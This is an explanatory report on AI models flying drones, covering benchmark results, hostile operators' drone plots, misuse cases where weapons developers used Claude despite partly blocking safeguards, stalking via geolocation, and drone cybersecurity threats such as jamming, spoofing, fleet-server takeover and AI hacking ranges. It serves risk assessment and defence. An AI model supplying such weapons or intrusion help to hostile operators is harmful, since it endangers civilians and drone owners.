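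In simulated tests of live command, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in about 78 per cent of flights to stationary targets and 51 per cent of flights to moving ones. GPT-5, which took less than half as long to choose each action, did better with moving targets than with stationary ones.

The moving targets travelled at only 0.3 metres a second outdoors, about a fifth of normal walking speed, and at half that indoors. A person walking at a normal speed of roughly 1.4 metres a second would cover almost five metres in the 3.5 seconds that Gemini 3.7 Flash took to choose one action. The results for moving targets therefore do not show that any of these models could keep up with someone walking down a street.

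A second simulator gives a rough idea of how well the large models would do if they could decide faster. It ran so slowly that when a model took four seconds to decide, the target moved for only about 0.4 simulated seconds. Claude Opus 5 rose from fourth place to second, with a success rate of 71 per cent, while the fast retrained model fell from 31 to 18 per cent. The second simulator's images also looked different, so speed may not explain the whole change.

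Pausing to think often made the models perform worse. One of the permitted actions lets a model pause and reason before its next move. When Park and colleagues removed that option, success with moving targets rose from 29 to 38 per cent across the ten models. A pause gives a moving target time to get away, although in one flight it had helped a model notice that it was approaching the wrong car. Removing the option also changed the instructions for a model that was stuck, which might explain part of the gain.

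The problem was clearer in flights with a real drone. The team tested five models on a small consumer drone in two rooms, with 20 flights per model.

| Model | Stationary target, successes in 10 flights | Moving target, successes in 10 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9 | 0 |
| Small open model, retrained | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 0 |
| Small open model, before retraining | 0 | 0 |

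Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always found a stationary object, such as an umbrella or an egg, but never caught a moving one, even at 0.15 metres a second. A small model that decides quickly was more useful for following a person than a much more capable model that decides slowly. Ten flights are too few to estimate success rates precisely, but the difference between nine successes and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

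### Several drones at once

When a model flies several drones directly, the delay grows because each reply has to include an action for every aircraft. Gemini 3.7 Flash could move a group of four simulated drones only about eight times a minute, and it completed half of its 30 missions. Qwen3.5-27B had a different problem. In 75 per cent of its movement orders, it sent all four drones toward the same point in their camera images, even though each camera showed a different scene.

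Results improved greatly when Park and colleagues divided the work. One model acted as commander and wrote a short instruction for each drone, and a separate copy of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 flew each aircraft. The group then moved 29 times a minute. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the commander in the 30 missions mentioned earlier, 28 of which succeeded. Every commercial and open-weight model did better as a commander than as a pilot of four drones, except the small retrained one, which did equally badly at both.

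The hardest missions required the drones to find three signs, read the number on each, and fly to the place marked with the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each completed 80 per cent of these missions as commanders, and no other model completed more than 40 per cent. The drones needed direction throughout the mission. When Gemini 3.7 Flash gave each drone only one order, at takeoff, all ten missions failed.

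These figures support part of the 2018 forecast that one person could launch many drones, since a person would only have to state the goal. In the real flights, Park and colleagues used two drones instead of four because a larger number interfered with one another's Wi-Fi. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed five of its six missions, Claude Opus 5 completed three and Qwen3.5-9B completed one. In five of the nine failures, the drones did not find and read all three numbers. In three, a model misread a number or added incorrectly. In the last, the commander had the right answer but no drone reached the target.

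## Hostile operators: what AI adds for people who intend harm

People used drones to harm others long before AI models could write flight software. A hostile operator can already buy a drone that holds itself steady and flies to a chosen point. How much AI adds depends on which steps these operators struggle with without it.

### What hostile operators already do

Armed groups in war zones have used drones for more than twenty years. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief from the Lowy Institute in Australia, traces this history from 2004, when the Lebanese group Hezbollah flew Iranian-made drones over Israel. Islamic State later adapted cheap consumer drones to scout, direct artillery, drop explosives and film propaganda. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. State-backed groups have more powerful aircraft.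 *Rogues with Robots* (Moreland, 2025) describes a January 2024 drone attack in Jordan in which the militia Kataib Hezbollah killed three US service members.

Outside war zones, most known attempts have failed. The table combines cases from Paterson and Khalil with one from June 2026, reported in sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump’s White House UFC event* (2026).

| Year | Place | Plan or attack | Outcome |
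|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | United States | Fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol | Arrest |
| 2018 | Venezuela | Kill the president with two armed drones | The attack failed |
| 2020 | Pennsylvania | Damage an electrical substation | The attack failed |
| 2023 | United Kingdom | Build attack drones for Islamic State | Arrest |
| 2024 | Arizona | Attack a Pride parade | Arrest |
| 2024 | Tennessee | Destroy an electrical substation | Arrest and guilty plea |
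| 2025 | Belgium | Attack elected officials | Authorities stopped the plot |
| 2025 | Queensland | Suspects had explosives and a bomb mounted on a drone | Seven arrests |
| 2026 | Washington | Attack buildings near a sports event at the White House | At least five arrests |

The 2026 case is the least certain, because its details come from unnamed officials.

Paterson and Khalil say that the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply in five years. They list cases rather than yearly totals, so the size of the increase is hard to judge. Some increase was likely anyway as more people bought drones. The table probably makes hostile operators look less capable than they are, because police find out about the careless ones. In 2024, US military sites reported about 350 drone intrusions, and investigators could not identify the operators. Some may have been hobbyists who ignored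 the rules.

A drone can do harm without carrying a weapon. In December 2018, reports of drones over Gatwick airport, near London, led to more than 1,000 flight cancellations in 33 hours, and Moreland notes that police never caught anyone. The man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used a drone to observe his targets beforehand. Criminals use drones to fly drugs and guns across borders, and a neo-Nazi in California used one to drop leaflets with swastikas on a concert.

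Neither Moreland nor Paterson and Khalil attribute any of these cases to an AI model, but that may be starting to change. In an October speech covered by the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, said his officers had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. He also described AI-enabled drones as a new twist. The newspaper gives no details of individual cases, so it is unclear whether any of the suspects had a working drone.

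### A plot that better software would not have saved

In the failed Tennessee plot, a 24-year-old white supremacist spent months planning to attack a substation in Nashville, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*. He watched the site and equipped a drone for it. The local paper Nashville Scene reports that he also made a test flight.

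He had an aircraft and could fly it, but he lacked explosives. Undercover informants gave him inert bombs, and federal agents arrested him just before he tried to launch. The U.S. Department of Justice said at the time that the FBI had already compromised the plot.

An AI model that wrote perfect flight software would not have helped him. He needed a restricted material and had to trust strangers, and either requirement was enough to stop him.

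### The obstacles AI lowers

AI reduces the need for scarce software skills. In March 2026 Paterson and Khalil wrote that AI-assisted navigation and object recognition already reduce the skill needed to fly a drone. But they thought developing such a system required advanced coding ability, testing facilities and specialist knowledge, and they saw 3D printing as an easier way for extremists to improve a drone. Their point about coding quickly became outdated, as models have since matched a capable team on most of the separate sub-tasks in Drone-Bench. Their points about testing and specialist knowledge are less outdated.

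AI can also help people steal software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, apparently linked to the state, that used Claude throughout its hacking operations. The group copied email from at least two makers of drone components and took the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the product was built. Few lone attackers could use such material, but a state can pass it on to the armed groups it supports.

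AI also saves the operator attention. Someone steering a drone can do little else and must stay within radio range. Software that can fly a route or follow a person frees the operator to do other things or leave. Ramos Silva and Burke kept a safety pilot ready on every real flight because they were responsible for any harm a crash might cause. A hostile operator may not care about bystanders, so software that no inspection company would accept could be good enough for him. He still has reasons to avoid a crash, since he would lose the drone and might leave evidence for the police.

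AI may also let one person direct more aircraft, as Park and colleagues' simulated missions with four drones suggest. Wi-Fi interference limited their real flights to two drones, and a hostile operator could run into the same problem. The operator would also still have to buy, prepare and transport every additional drone.

### The obstacles AI leaves

Drone software has to be tested in flight, which takes equipment, space and repeated failures. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026) describes reporter Matt Smith's attempt to build an autonomous attack drone with help from chatbots. The prototype flew a preset route and crashed, and it never became a working weapon. Smith found the physical construction much harder than the software. He had no engineering background and the project took 11 months, according to a companion piece in Mother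 Jones, *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026), whose title overstates his success.

Smith's failure is one person's experience, and someone who already builds drones as a hobby would have avoided many of his mistakes. Smith also hired people who knew about drones, so he had more help than chatbots alone could give him. Still, his attempt gives a rough idea of how far a beginner gets when AI supplies the instructions and he has to do the physical work, which software benchmarks don't measure.

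Governments have far more money and can test their weapons in battle, yet they also find full autonomy difficult. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that forces in Ukraine rarely use it because it is not very reliable. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone that flew entirely under AI control. On 6 July 2026 it hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia before reaching its target, and the explosion killed three civilians. Experts the newspaper consulted called the system experimental.

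The Zaporizhzhia attack shows that an unreliable weapon can still kill. Accuracy matters less to a group that wants to kill anyone at all than to one that wants to destroy a particular object, because a miss can be as deadly as a hit. Counting only the attacks that reach their target would therefore understate the danger to the public.

Plotters still risk being caught by the police, and AI can increase that risk. Someone who asks a model on a company's servers for help leaves a record with that company. 444's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek* (2026) reports on a 16-year-old in the Hungarian city of Győr who had written to a chatbot about violent attacks and weapons for carrying them out. The American company that ran the chatbot told the FBI, which told the Hungarian police, and they arrested him in September.

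Two months later, Pakistani investigators arrested a 17-year-old in Lahore over an alleged plan to bomb his college. Rediff's *Pakistan Arrests Teen For Alleged AI-Assisted Bomb Plot On School* (2026) says the investigators acted on information from the FBI and from the provider of Claude. They found no explosives and did not yet know whether the plan had gone beyond the conversations. Neither case involved a drone. Both suspects were teenagers who stated their intentions openly, and a more careful person would be harder to notice.

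### The Russia-based swarm project

The most advanced drone project among Anthropic's cases came from a small team in Russia. The team set out to build an armed swarm that would choose its own targets, including people, and attack them without a human decision. It set its missions in Ukraine. The team began work in mid-May 2026 and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test much of the software.

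The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew with it. Success in simulation may not carry over to real flight, as Claude Fable 5's navigation failures with a real drone showed in Drone-Bench.

Anthropic is more confident about what the team did than about who was behind it. It thinks the members were probably freelancers who took both civilian and military work, and not part of the Russian state. It also sees ties to a regional university. The members claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian funding bodies, which Anthropic could not verify. If they did have that money, there is fairly little difference between this freelance team and a state programme. It would be more worrying for anyone trying to predict who might build such a system if a handful of contractors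 got this far without state funding.

Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and banned them. Eight had done only ordinary freelance work, so reviewing those eight alone would have revealed no sign of weapons. A ban stops further help, but it cannot remove code already on the team's computers.

### Help for specialists or for beginners?

The swarm is one of four cases in which Anthropic found people using Claude to develop weapons software. Anthropic says the people in all four cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. AI took the place of additional engineers, so a small team could attempt work that would otherwise have needed a larger one. But the cases do not support the 2018 forecast by Brundage and colleagues that people with little skill would be able to do what had required experts.

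A group in northern Yemen shows the same pattern with guided rockets. It used Claude Code instead of human software engineers and gave several copies of the model different jobs. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours members were asking Claude why. They still needed the physical test, though AI may have helped them learn from it. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a working weapon.

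These cases are little help in judging how common such projects are. Anthropic chose them because they were the most notable it had found, and it can investigate only people who use its own models. The evidence is private account records, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions about who the users were or how much Claude helped them. Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate how useful its product is to weapons developers, but it does have an interest in showing that it catches them.

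### Simulated attacks on a vehicle

Anthropic released *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* on 10 September 2026, the same day it published those cases. In three of its tests, models had to write flight software for a small simulated drone. The drone had to reach a vehicle in one test, release a dummy load over a target in another, and fly to a destination with unreliable satellite positioning in the third.

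In the vehicle test, a model wrote the drone's software, launched the drone, and revised the software after each launch based on the result. It had 12 launches per trial, and conditions varied slightly each time so that it could not memorise a solution. Each model completed five trials in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches.

Claude Opus 5 did best and reached the vehicle in 20 per cent of its launches. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, reached it in 1.6 per cent. When the vehicle was parked and easy to see, the rates were 80 and 15 per cent, so almost all of Kimi K3's successes came from the easiest setting. No model could consistently reach the vehicle in the hardest settings.

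The 20 per cent figure is an average over settings that Anthropic chose, and a different mix would have produced a different number. It also includes early launches that a model made with unfinished software. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it is not an estimate of the chance that a real attack would succeed.

The gap between the two models matters because a hostile operator can run an open-weight model privately, with no supervision and no record left with an AI company. On this test, he would get much weaker software by doing so. The disadvantage was smaller on the simplest versions of the other two tests, where Kimi K3 came fairly close to the leading models, and Anthropic expects open-weight models to catch up on the harder ones eventually.

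### Are the results a floor?

Anthropic argues that its results show the least these models can do. The models worked alone, without internet access, a ready-made solution to build on or anyone to examine the flight data closely. A determined person could provide all three, and Anthropic thinks a human partner could correct many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back.

This is convincing for the simulation, where a person and a model together would almost certainly score higher than the model alone. It is much less convincing for real drones, because the simulation also removes difficulties. Anthropic acknowledges that its simulated images are far simpler than the real world, which makes parts of the task easier, though it thinks other parts are harder than they would be in reality. It also accepts that nothing can replace testing with hardware. A score could therefore understate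 what a model can contribute while overstating what would work outdoors.

Anthropic gives two reasons to still take the tests seriously. Its investigators have found people using models for this kind of work, and the tests separate strong models from weak ones, so later improvements in scores should be meaningful. The real cases confirm that weapons developers find the models useful, but not that good scores in simulation lead to working weapons, since the rocket test apparently failed and the swarm has no reported flight. The ranking of models is good evidence that they are improving, but it does not show how close the best of them is to a dependable result.

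As Anthropic says, the tests also do not measure uplift directly, because they include no comparison with people who have only existing tools, such as open-source flight software and online tutorials. If an experienced hobbyist could build a better system with those tools in a week, the 20 per cent would represent very little uplift for him, though it could still help someone who cannot program a great deal. Anthropic expects that a lack of materials and manufacturing equipment will still hold many groups back, and it considers whether AI can help them with that an important question for future research.

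### Stalking and unlawful surveillance

A drone that follows someone without their consent harms them even if it never touches them. The victim loses privacy and may be afraid to go outside or stand near a window. Stalking by drone avoids most of the obstacles that stop armed plots. It needs no explosives or accomplices, so the stalker has no supplier who might be an informant. If a flight fails, the stalker can try again the next day.

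AI could therefore make a bigger difference to stalking than to bombing. In the earlier five-step calculation, AI's help with software produced only a fifth as many extra successes when another step required a restricted item, and a stalker doesn't need one. Much of the difficulty for a stalker is software, and following a recognised person is the part of Drone-Bench that models do best. The $100 drone that OODA Loop reported on had already followed a recognised person inside a house.

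Organisations that can pay for this technology already have it. The Appeal describes hours of video from San Francisco police drones, which could navigate by themselves and often locked on to people and number plates. AI-written software could give a private individual something similar, without a police budget or the rules that bind a police force. The video became public because it was accidentally left open on the website of the drones' supplier, and it included scenes of people going about their day. Even lawful surveillance can also expose people to strangers if the recordings are stored carelessly.

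Before a drone can follow a person, its operator has to know roughly where that person is. Anthropic argues that the work of finding people protects most of them more than secrecy does. Many people leave enough traces online to be located, but an analyst would need a long time to put them together. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to link and classify the social media accounts in a typical set of posts. A person would need about two and a half hours just to read the posts. Anthropic generated them artificially and warns that they were not fully realistic.

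Two other tests used real data. In the first, Mythos Preview guessed the locations of 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr with a median error of 37 kilometres, and came within one kilometre for 24 per cent of them. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, had a median error of 151 kilometres, although they played with street-level images that they could turn and move through. In the second test, models read a week of posts by each of 1,697 people on Twitter and tried to work out where they lived. The best model had a median error of 20 kilometres.

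A small drone can search a street but not a metropolitan area, so an error of 20 or 37 kilometres is far too large. The danger is to the minority of people whom a model locates much more precisely. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 of the Twitter users, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic considers 23 of those mostly lucky guesses. Of the rest, 95 had mentioned a specific place, such as a street, a hall of residence or a named venue, and the models located the other 17 from their dialect, interests and references to local events.

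These abilities matter most when the stalker is a stranger, or when the victim has moved away to escape him. A former partner often knows the victim's address already, so he is more likely to need software that makes the drone follow her when she leaves the house.

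## Cyberattacks on drones and the systems that command them

When an intruder takes over a drone, its owner is one of the victims, unlike a stalker who uses his own drone. The intruder does not need to buy an aircraft, and he can be in another country if he gets in over the internet.

An attacker could get in through any of a drone's connections, so security engineers ask which of five properties could fail at each one. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data, and integrity means nobody has tampered with it. Authentication is proof that a person or message is genuine. Authorisation limits what a genuine user may do. Availability means the system works when its owner needs it.

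| Point of exposure | What can fail | Possible consequence | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Authentication, confidentiality, availability | Outsiders watch the video, cut off the pilot or give orders | Encryption, authentication of commands, a safe response to lost contact |
| Satellite positioning | Integrity, availability | The drone strays or crashes | Cross-checked sensors, manual control |
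| Ground control station | Integrity | An intruder gives orders in the operator's name | A dedicated computer on a separate network |
| Operator account | Authentication, authorisation | A stranger logs in, copies data or commands a flight | A second proof of identity, narrow permissions |
| Fleet server | Authorisation, availability | The owner loses or has to ground every drone at once | Separated networks, limits stored on each drone |
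| Software updates | Integrity | Malicious code reaches many customers | Signed updates, inspection before installation |
| Suppliers | Confidentiality, integrity | Thieves copy designs, or a faulty part ends up in many drones | Independent security reviews, a list of all components |

A drone can also carry equipment for breaking into someone else's network. In RAND's framework, the drone is then the means of an attack.

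### Radio links and satellite signals

A radio link needs encryption, so that outsiders cannot read the video and position reports, and authentication, so that the drone can reject their commands. Some drones from DJI, a large Chinese manufacturer, did not fully authenticate commands. According to *Otkriven ozbiljan propust na DJI dronovima*, a report from the Bosnian news site Mondo, 16 DJI models accepted most Bluetooth commands without checking that they came from a trusted device. An attacker needed no account or password but had to be within Bluetooth range. The flaw, CVE-2026-78306, has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10.

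In controlled tests, researchers changed a drone's settings, deleted stored data, cut its connection to the pilot and switched it off. They did not show that an outsider could send it flight commands, so they did not demonstrate a complete takeover, but losing the pilot's connection during a flight could still be dangerous. DJI's latest firmware, the software built into the device, repairs the flaw for owners who install it. Mondo reports no evidence of real attacks.

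When a drone loses contact, its autopilot limits the damage by following a preset rule to hover or fly home. But to fly home, a drone usually has to know its location, which most drones get from satellites. Attackers can jam the satellite signals by drowning them out, or spoof them by sending false ones. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, warns that a drone can go off course this way without detecting that anything is wrong.

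In late 2022, the German manufacturer Quantum Systems' reconnaissance drones in Ukraine, which had worked well for months, began to fall from the sky on their way back from missions. Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię. Niemcy rozwiązali zagadkę* explains that Russian forces were jamming the satellite signals, so the drones lost their way. The company responded with AI-based software that acts as a backup pilot, and with a manual mode that lets a person land the drone using a video game controller.

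Cross-checking the sensors can also help. If the satellite receiver shows that the drone has jumped 300 metres sideways but the inertial sensors have measured no such movement, the autopilot can disregard the receiver. Inertial sensors cannot replace it for long because their small errors add up, so the drone also needs another reference, such as a camera that recognises the ground below, or a pilot who can take over. However, manipulated images can mislead the AI that interprets the camera's view.

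### Control stations and operator accounts

An intruder who controls the ground control station can bypass the protections on the radio link, because the station will encrypt and authenticate his commands just as it does the operator's. For this reason, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends a dedicated controller instead of a phone or tablet that the operator also uses for tasks such as email. It also recommends keeping drones on a separate network. This protects the owner's other systems as well as the drones, because an attacker who has compromised a drone could use its connection to get into those systems.

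Control software written by AI needs particular attention. The Canadian agency says people who build their own drones should use open-source code that a verified organisation has audited. Burke relied on flight tests instead of reading his AI-written code. Such tests can show that a drone fails to take off on command, but they would not normally show that a stranger can give the same command. Burke's program may not have this flaw, but his tests were not designed to find it.

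Many companies control their drones through a website, so a stolen or guessed password may be enough to get in. Global Times' *China's MSS warns of foreign spy attacks targeting networked drones* reports that China's Ministry of State Security has warned about attacks on the online platforms companies use for inspection flights. The ministry says users overseas got past the login of one large company's platform and viewed inspection records, flight logs and equipment lists. It blames foreign intelligence agencies for such attacks.

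A security ministry writing in state media is not a neutral source on foreign spies, but the weak passwords, unpatched software flaws and badly defined user roles it describes are common in other industries too. The reported case involved a loss of data, and the ministry warns that attackers who get further into such a platform could also issue flight commands.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, makes a stolen password much less useful. Narrow permissions limit the damage if someone gets in anyway. An employee who only downloads photographs of roofs does not need permission to change a flight boundary.

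Operators who fly drones through a language model also have to protect the key to their account with the AI provider. In one criminal case that Anthropic investigated, an attacker used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks. A thief with such a key could run the model at the owner's expense, but to control the drone he would need access to the server that turns the model's output into commands, like the one Ramos Silva and Burke built.

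### Forty drones and one server

A fleet server lets a company plan flights, send commands and collect data for all its drones in one place. To illustrate how this changes the risk, suppose a company has forty drones, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being taken over in any year (these numbers are invented). The expected number of takeovers is 40 × 0.01, or 0.4 a year.

Now suppose that nobody can take over a drone individually, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an intruder gains control of the shared server and with it the whole fleet. The expected number is also 0.4 (0.01 × 40). The table adds a third arrangement, in which the company divides the fleet among four servers, each with an independent 1 per cent risk.

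| In one year | Forty separate risks | One shared server | Four servers, ten drones each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of drones taken over | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of losing at least one drone | 33.1% | 1% | 3.9% |
| Chance of losing two or more | 6.1% | 1% | 3.9% |
| Chance of losing all forty | Practically zero | 1% | One in 100 million |

If the risks are separate, the company will probably lose a drone every few years and can deal with each case as it comes. It will probably lose nothing for decades with one server, but a single break-in could give an intruder control of forty aircraft, too many for staff with remote controls to recover. Ten years without a break-in would be little reassurance, because a server with this level of risk has a 90 per cent chance of going that long without one.

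A real fleet faces both kinds of risk. If each drone has its own 1 per cent risk and the server adds another, the expected number of takeovers is about 0.8 a year.

Dividing the fleet among four servers makes a break-in somewhere more likely but caps the usual loss at ten drones. The cap holds only if the servers are independent. If all four run the same faulty software or share an administrator's password, one attack could still reach the whole fleet. Forty drones of the same model are not fully independent either, since they share flaws, though an attacker exploiting the DJI flaw would have had to go near each drone.

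Limits stored on each drone still work when an intruder controls the server. If each drone is programmed to stay inside a boundary that only someone standing beside the drone can change, the intruder can ground the fleet or drain its batteries but cannot send it into traffic.

Criminals already look for this kind of shared access to physical equipment. Anthropic reports that members of one extortion ring broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. It does not say that they ever did so. Another member of the ring broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations.

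### False updates

An update server is another place where one break-in can affect many drones. Quantum Systems confirmed on 12 November 2026 that it had discovered intruders in its network in late October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms*. The intruders had disguised malicious code as an update for QBase, the company's software for ground control and mission planning.

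The false update reached several customers' servers, including those of the German armed forces. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* (2026) reports that security checks found it there before it reached any aircraft. The company said users were at no risk, but the German armed forces grounded all their Quantum Systems drones while the authorities investigated. Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*, citing the Financial Times, describes the grounding as a precaution and says it kept the company out of a recent army exercise. The intruders therefore disrupted the fleet without controlling any drones. Nobody has publicly identified them.

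A digital signature is the standard defence against false updates. The developer uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the contents of the update. The customer's device holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. If anyone changes the update, the check fails and the device refuses to install it.

This signature check on the autopilot can reject altered firmware even if it comes from a website that looks genuine. On 24 July 2026 an intruder gained control of the web address of CubePilot, an Australian company whose autopilots fly on drones for surveying, farming, rescue and defence. Visitors that day may have connected to the intruder's servers, which had certificates that made them look genuine. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* reports that the company recovered the address the same day, then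 asked customers not to install any firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished its safety checks.

Signatures do not help if malicious code gets into an update before the developer signs it. The Quantum Systems intruders were inside the company's own network, so inspections by customers were a valuable second check. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises owners to scan updates in an isolated environment and to ask whether they can return to the previous version if something goes wrong.

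Attackers can also do harm by stopping updates. In July 2025 unknown intruders compromised servers that distributed "1001", firmware that adapts consumer drones for Russia's war in Ukraine and helps them resist false satellite signals. Almost 200,000 Russian drones had the firmware by March 2025. The developers said that it was unaffected but that they could no longer distribute it, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*.

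### Stolen designs

Anthropic uses the name GTG-20006 for the Russian espionage group that took a drone vision system's development kit with Claude's help. Its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking operation. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had a recurring interest in drone technology.

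The group got in mainly by phishing, tricking people into giving access to their accounts. AI carried out parts of the break-ins and helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People adjusted the AI's instructions and chose the targets, which included a company that builds military drones.

A development kit contains the software that other engineers need to build on a product. The group used this one to work out the vision system's overall design, hardware parts and suppliers. It also learned details of a product the company had not announced. Anthropic does not report that the group used any of this to take over a drone.

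The theft still matters, because someone who knows how a vision system works can look for flaws in it without alerting its maker. If several manufacturers use the same system, one flaw could affect all their drones. The list of suppliers also identifies other companies to attack. In war, stolen designs can help an enemy build defences, and redesigning an aircraft in response can take years. 24 Kanal's *Хакери атакують ланцюг поставок дронів для України* (2026), an article on a separate hacking campaign against Ukraine's drone suppliers, warns that Ukraine could lose its technical advantage if the designs or settings of interceptor drones are stolen.

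Buyers can do little about a supplier's security except ask about it before they buy. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests requesting a list of all software components and an independent analysis of the drone's vulnerabilities. Without the list, an owner who hears about a flaw in a vision system may not know whether their drones contain it. Ordinary commercial drones generally use mass-market parts from poorly secured supply chains, so their makers may not be able to provide this information.

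### Have takeovers hurt anyone?

The accounts of the DJI flaw and of the break-ins at Quantum Systems and CubePilot mention no injuries. Jamming has destroyed drones in Ukraine, but it takes control away from the owner without giving it to anyone else.

*How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a more serious allegation by Lithuania, that Russia steers Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, apparently by spoofing. Someone who can choose where another country's drone goes has at least partly taken it over, even without sending it a command. Days after Lithuania made the allegation, one of Russia's own drones wounded two civilians in Romania, so those injuries did not result from a takeover.

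A takeover may still have injured someone elsewhere. The cause of a crash in wartime can be hard to establish, and an army has good reasons not to admit that an enemy redirected its aircraft.

### AI's growing skill at cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from less than threefold to almost sixfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted.

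These estimates are imprecise because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed those almost every time. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which makes scores comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten. An earlier version of the model had failed to complete Cooling Tower in April. Nobody defended either network, and the models started with network access.

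AISI announced results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a research company with strong security and no planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrator control of the research network. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

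| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without human help.

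None of these ranges was a drone system, but fleet servers, update servers and suppliers' offices are on ordinary company networks. The results therefore matter most for these targets, where one break-in can affect many drones. AI makes less difference when an attacker needs a transmitter or has to be nearby. It might help him find a flaw in a drone's firmware, but to exploit that flaw over Bluetooth he would still have to bring a device within range.

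Low cost may matter as much as skill. A surveying company with five drones was once hardly worth a skilled hacker's time, but it could become a worthwhile target if an attack costs a few hundred dollars and needs little supervision. Anthropic concludes from its own cases that obscurity no longer protects anyone whose systems are on the internet. If cheaper attacks tripled the yearly risk to the forty-drone company's server, the expected number of takeovers through it would rise from 0.4 to 1.2, even if the drones themselves were no easier to attack.

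### What AI gives defenders

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, describes using AI to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends that developers use AI to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. AISI's engineers have used leading models to search their own research platform for faulty settings.

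A drone maker could check its firmware this way before it sells any drones. It would have an advantage over outsiders because it has the source code and knows what each part should do. Such a review could probably find a flaw like the one in the DJI drones, a missing check on who sends a command. The maker's fix would then protect every owner who installs the update.

Defenders may also get strong models earlier than many attackers. If the developer of a closed model turns attackers away, they may have to wait for an equally good open-weight model. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to the Astra models during 2027, which would leave drone makers little time to review years of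 older code.

Finding flaws faster only helps if owners also repair them faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems they can no longer update. Drone owners have reason to hesitate, because a customer that installed every Quantum Systems update immediately might have passed the malicious one on to its aircraft. A device can check a signature in seconds, but inspecting an update properly takes longer. An owner could reduce the conflict between updating quickly and updating safely by keeping the drones on the ground while it inspects the update, or by trying the update on one aircraft before installing it on the other 39.

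## Misleading the AI that flies the drone, and checking its commands

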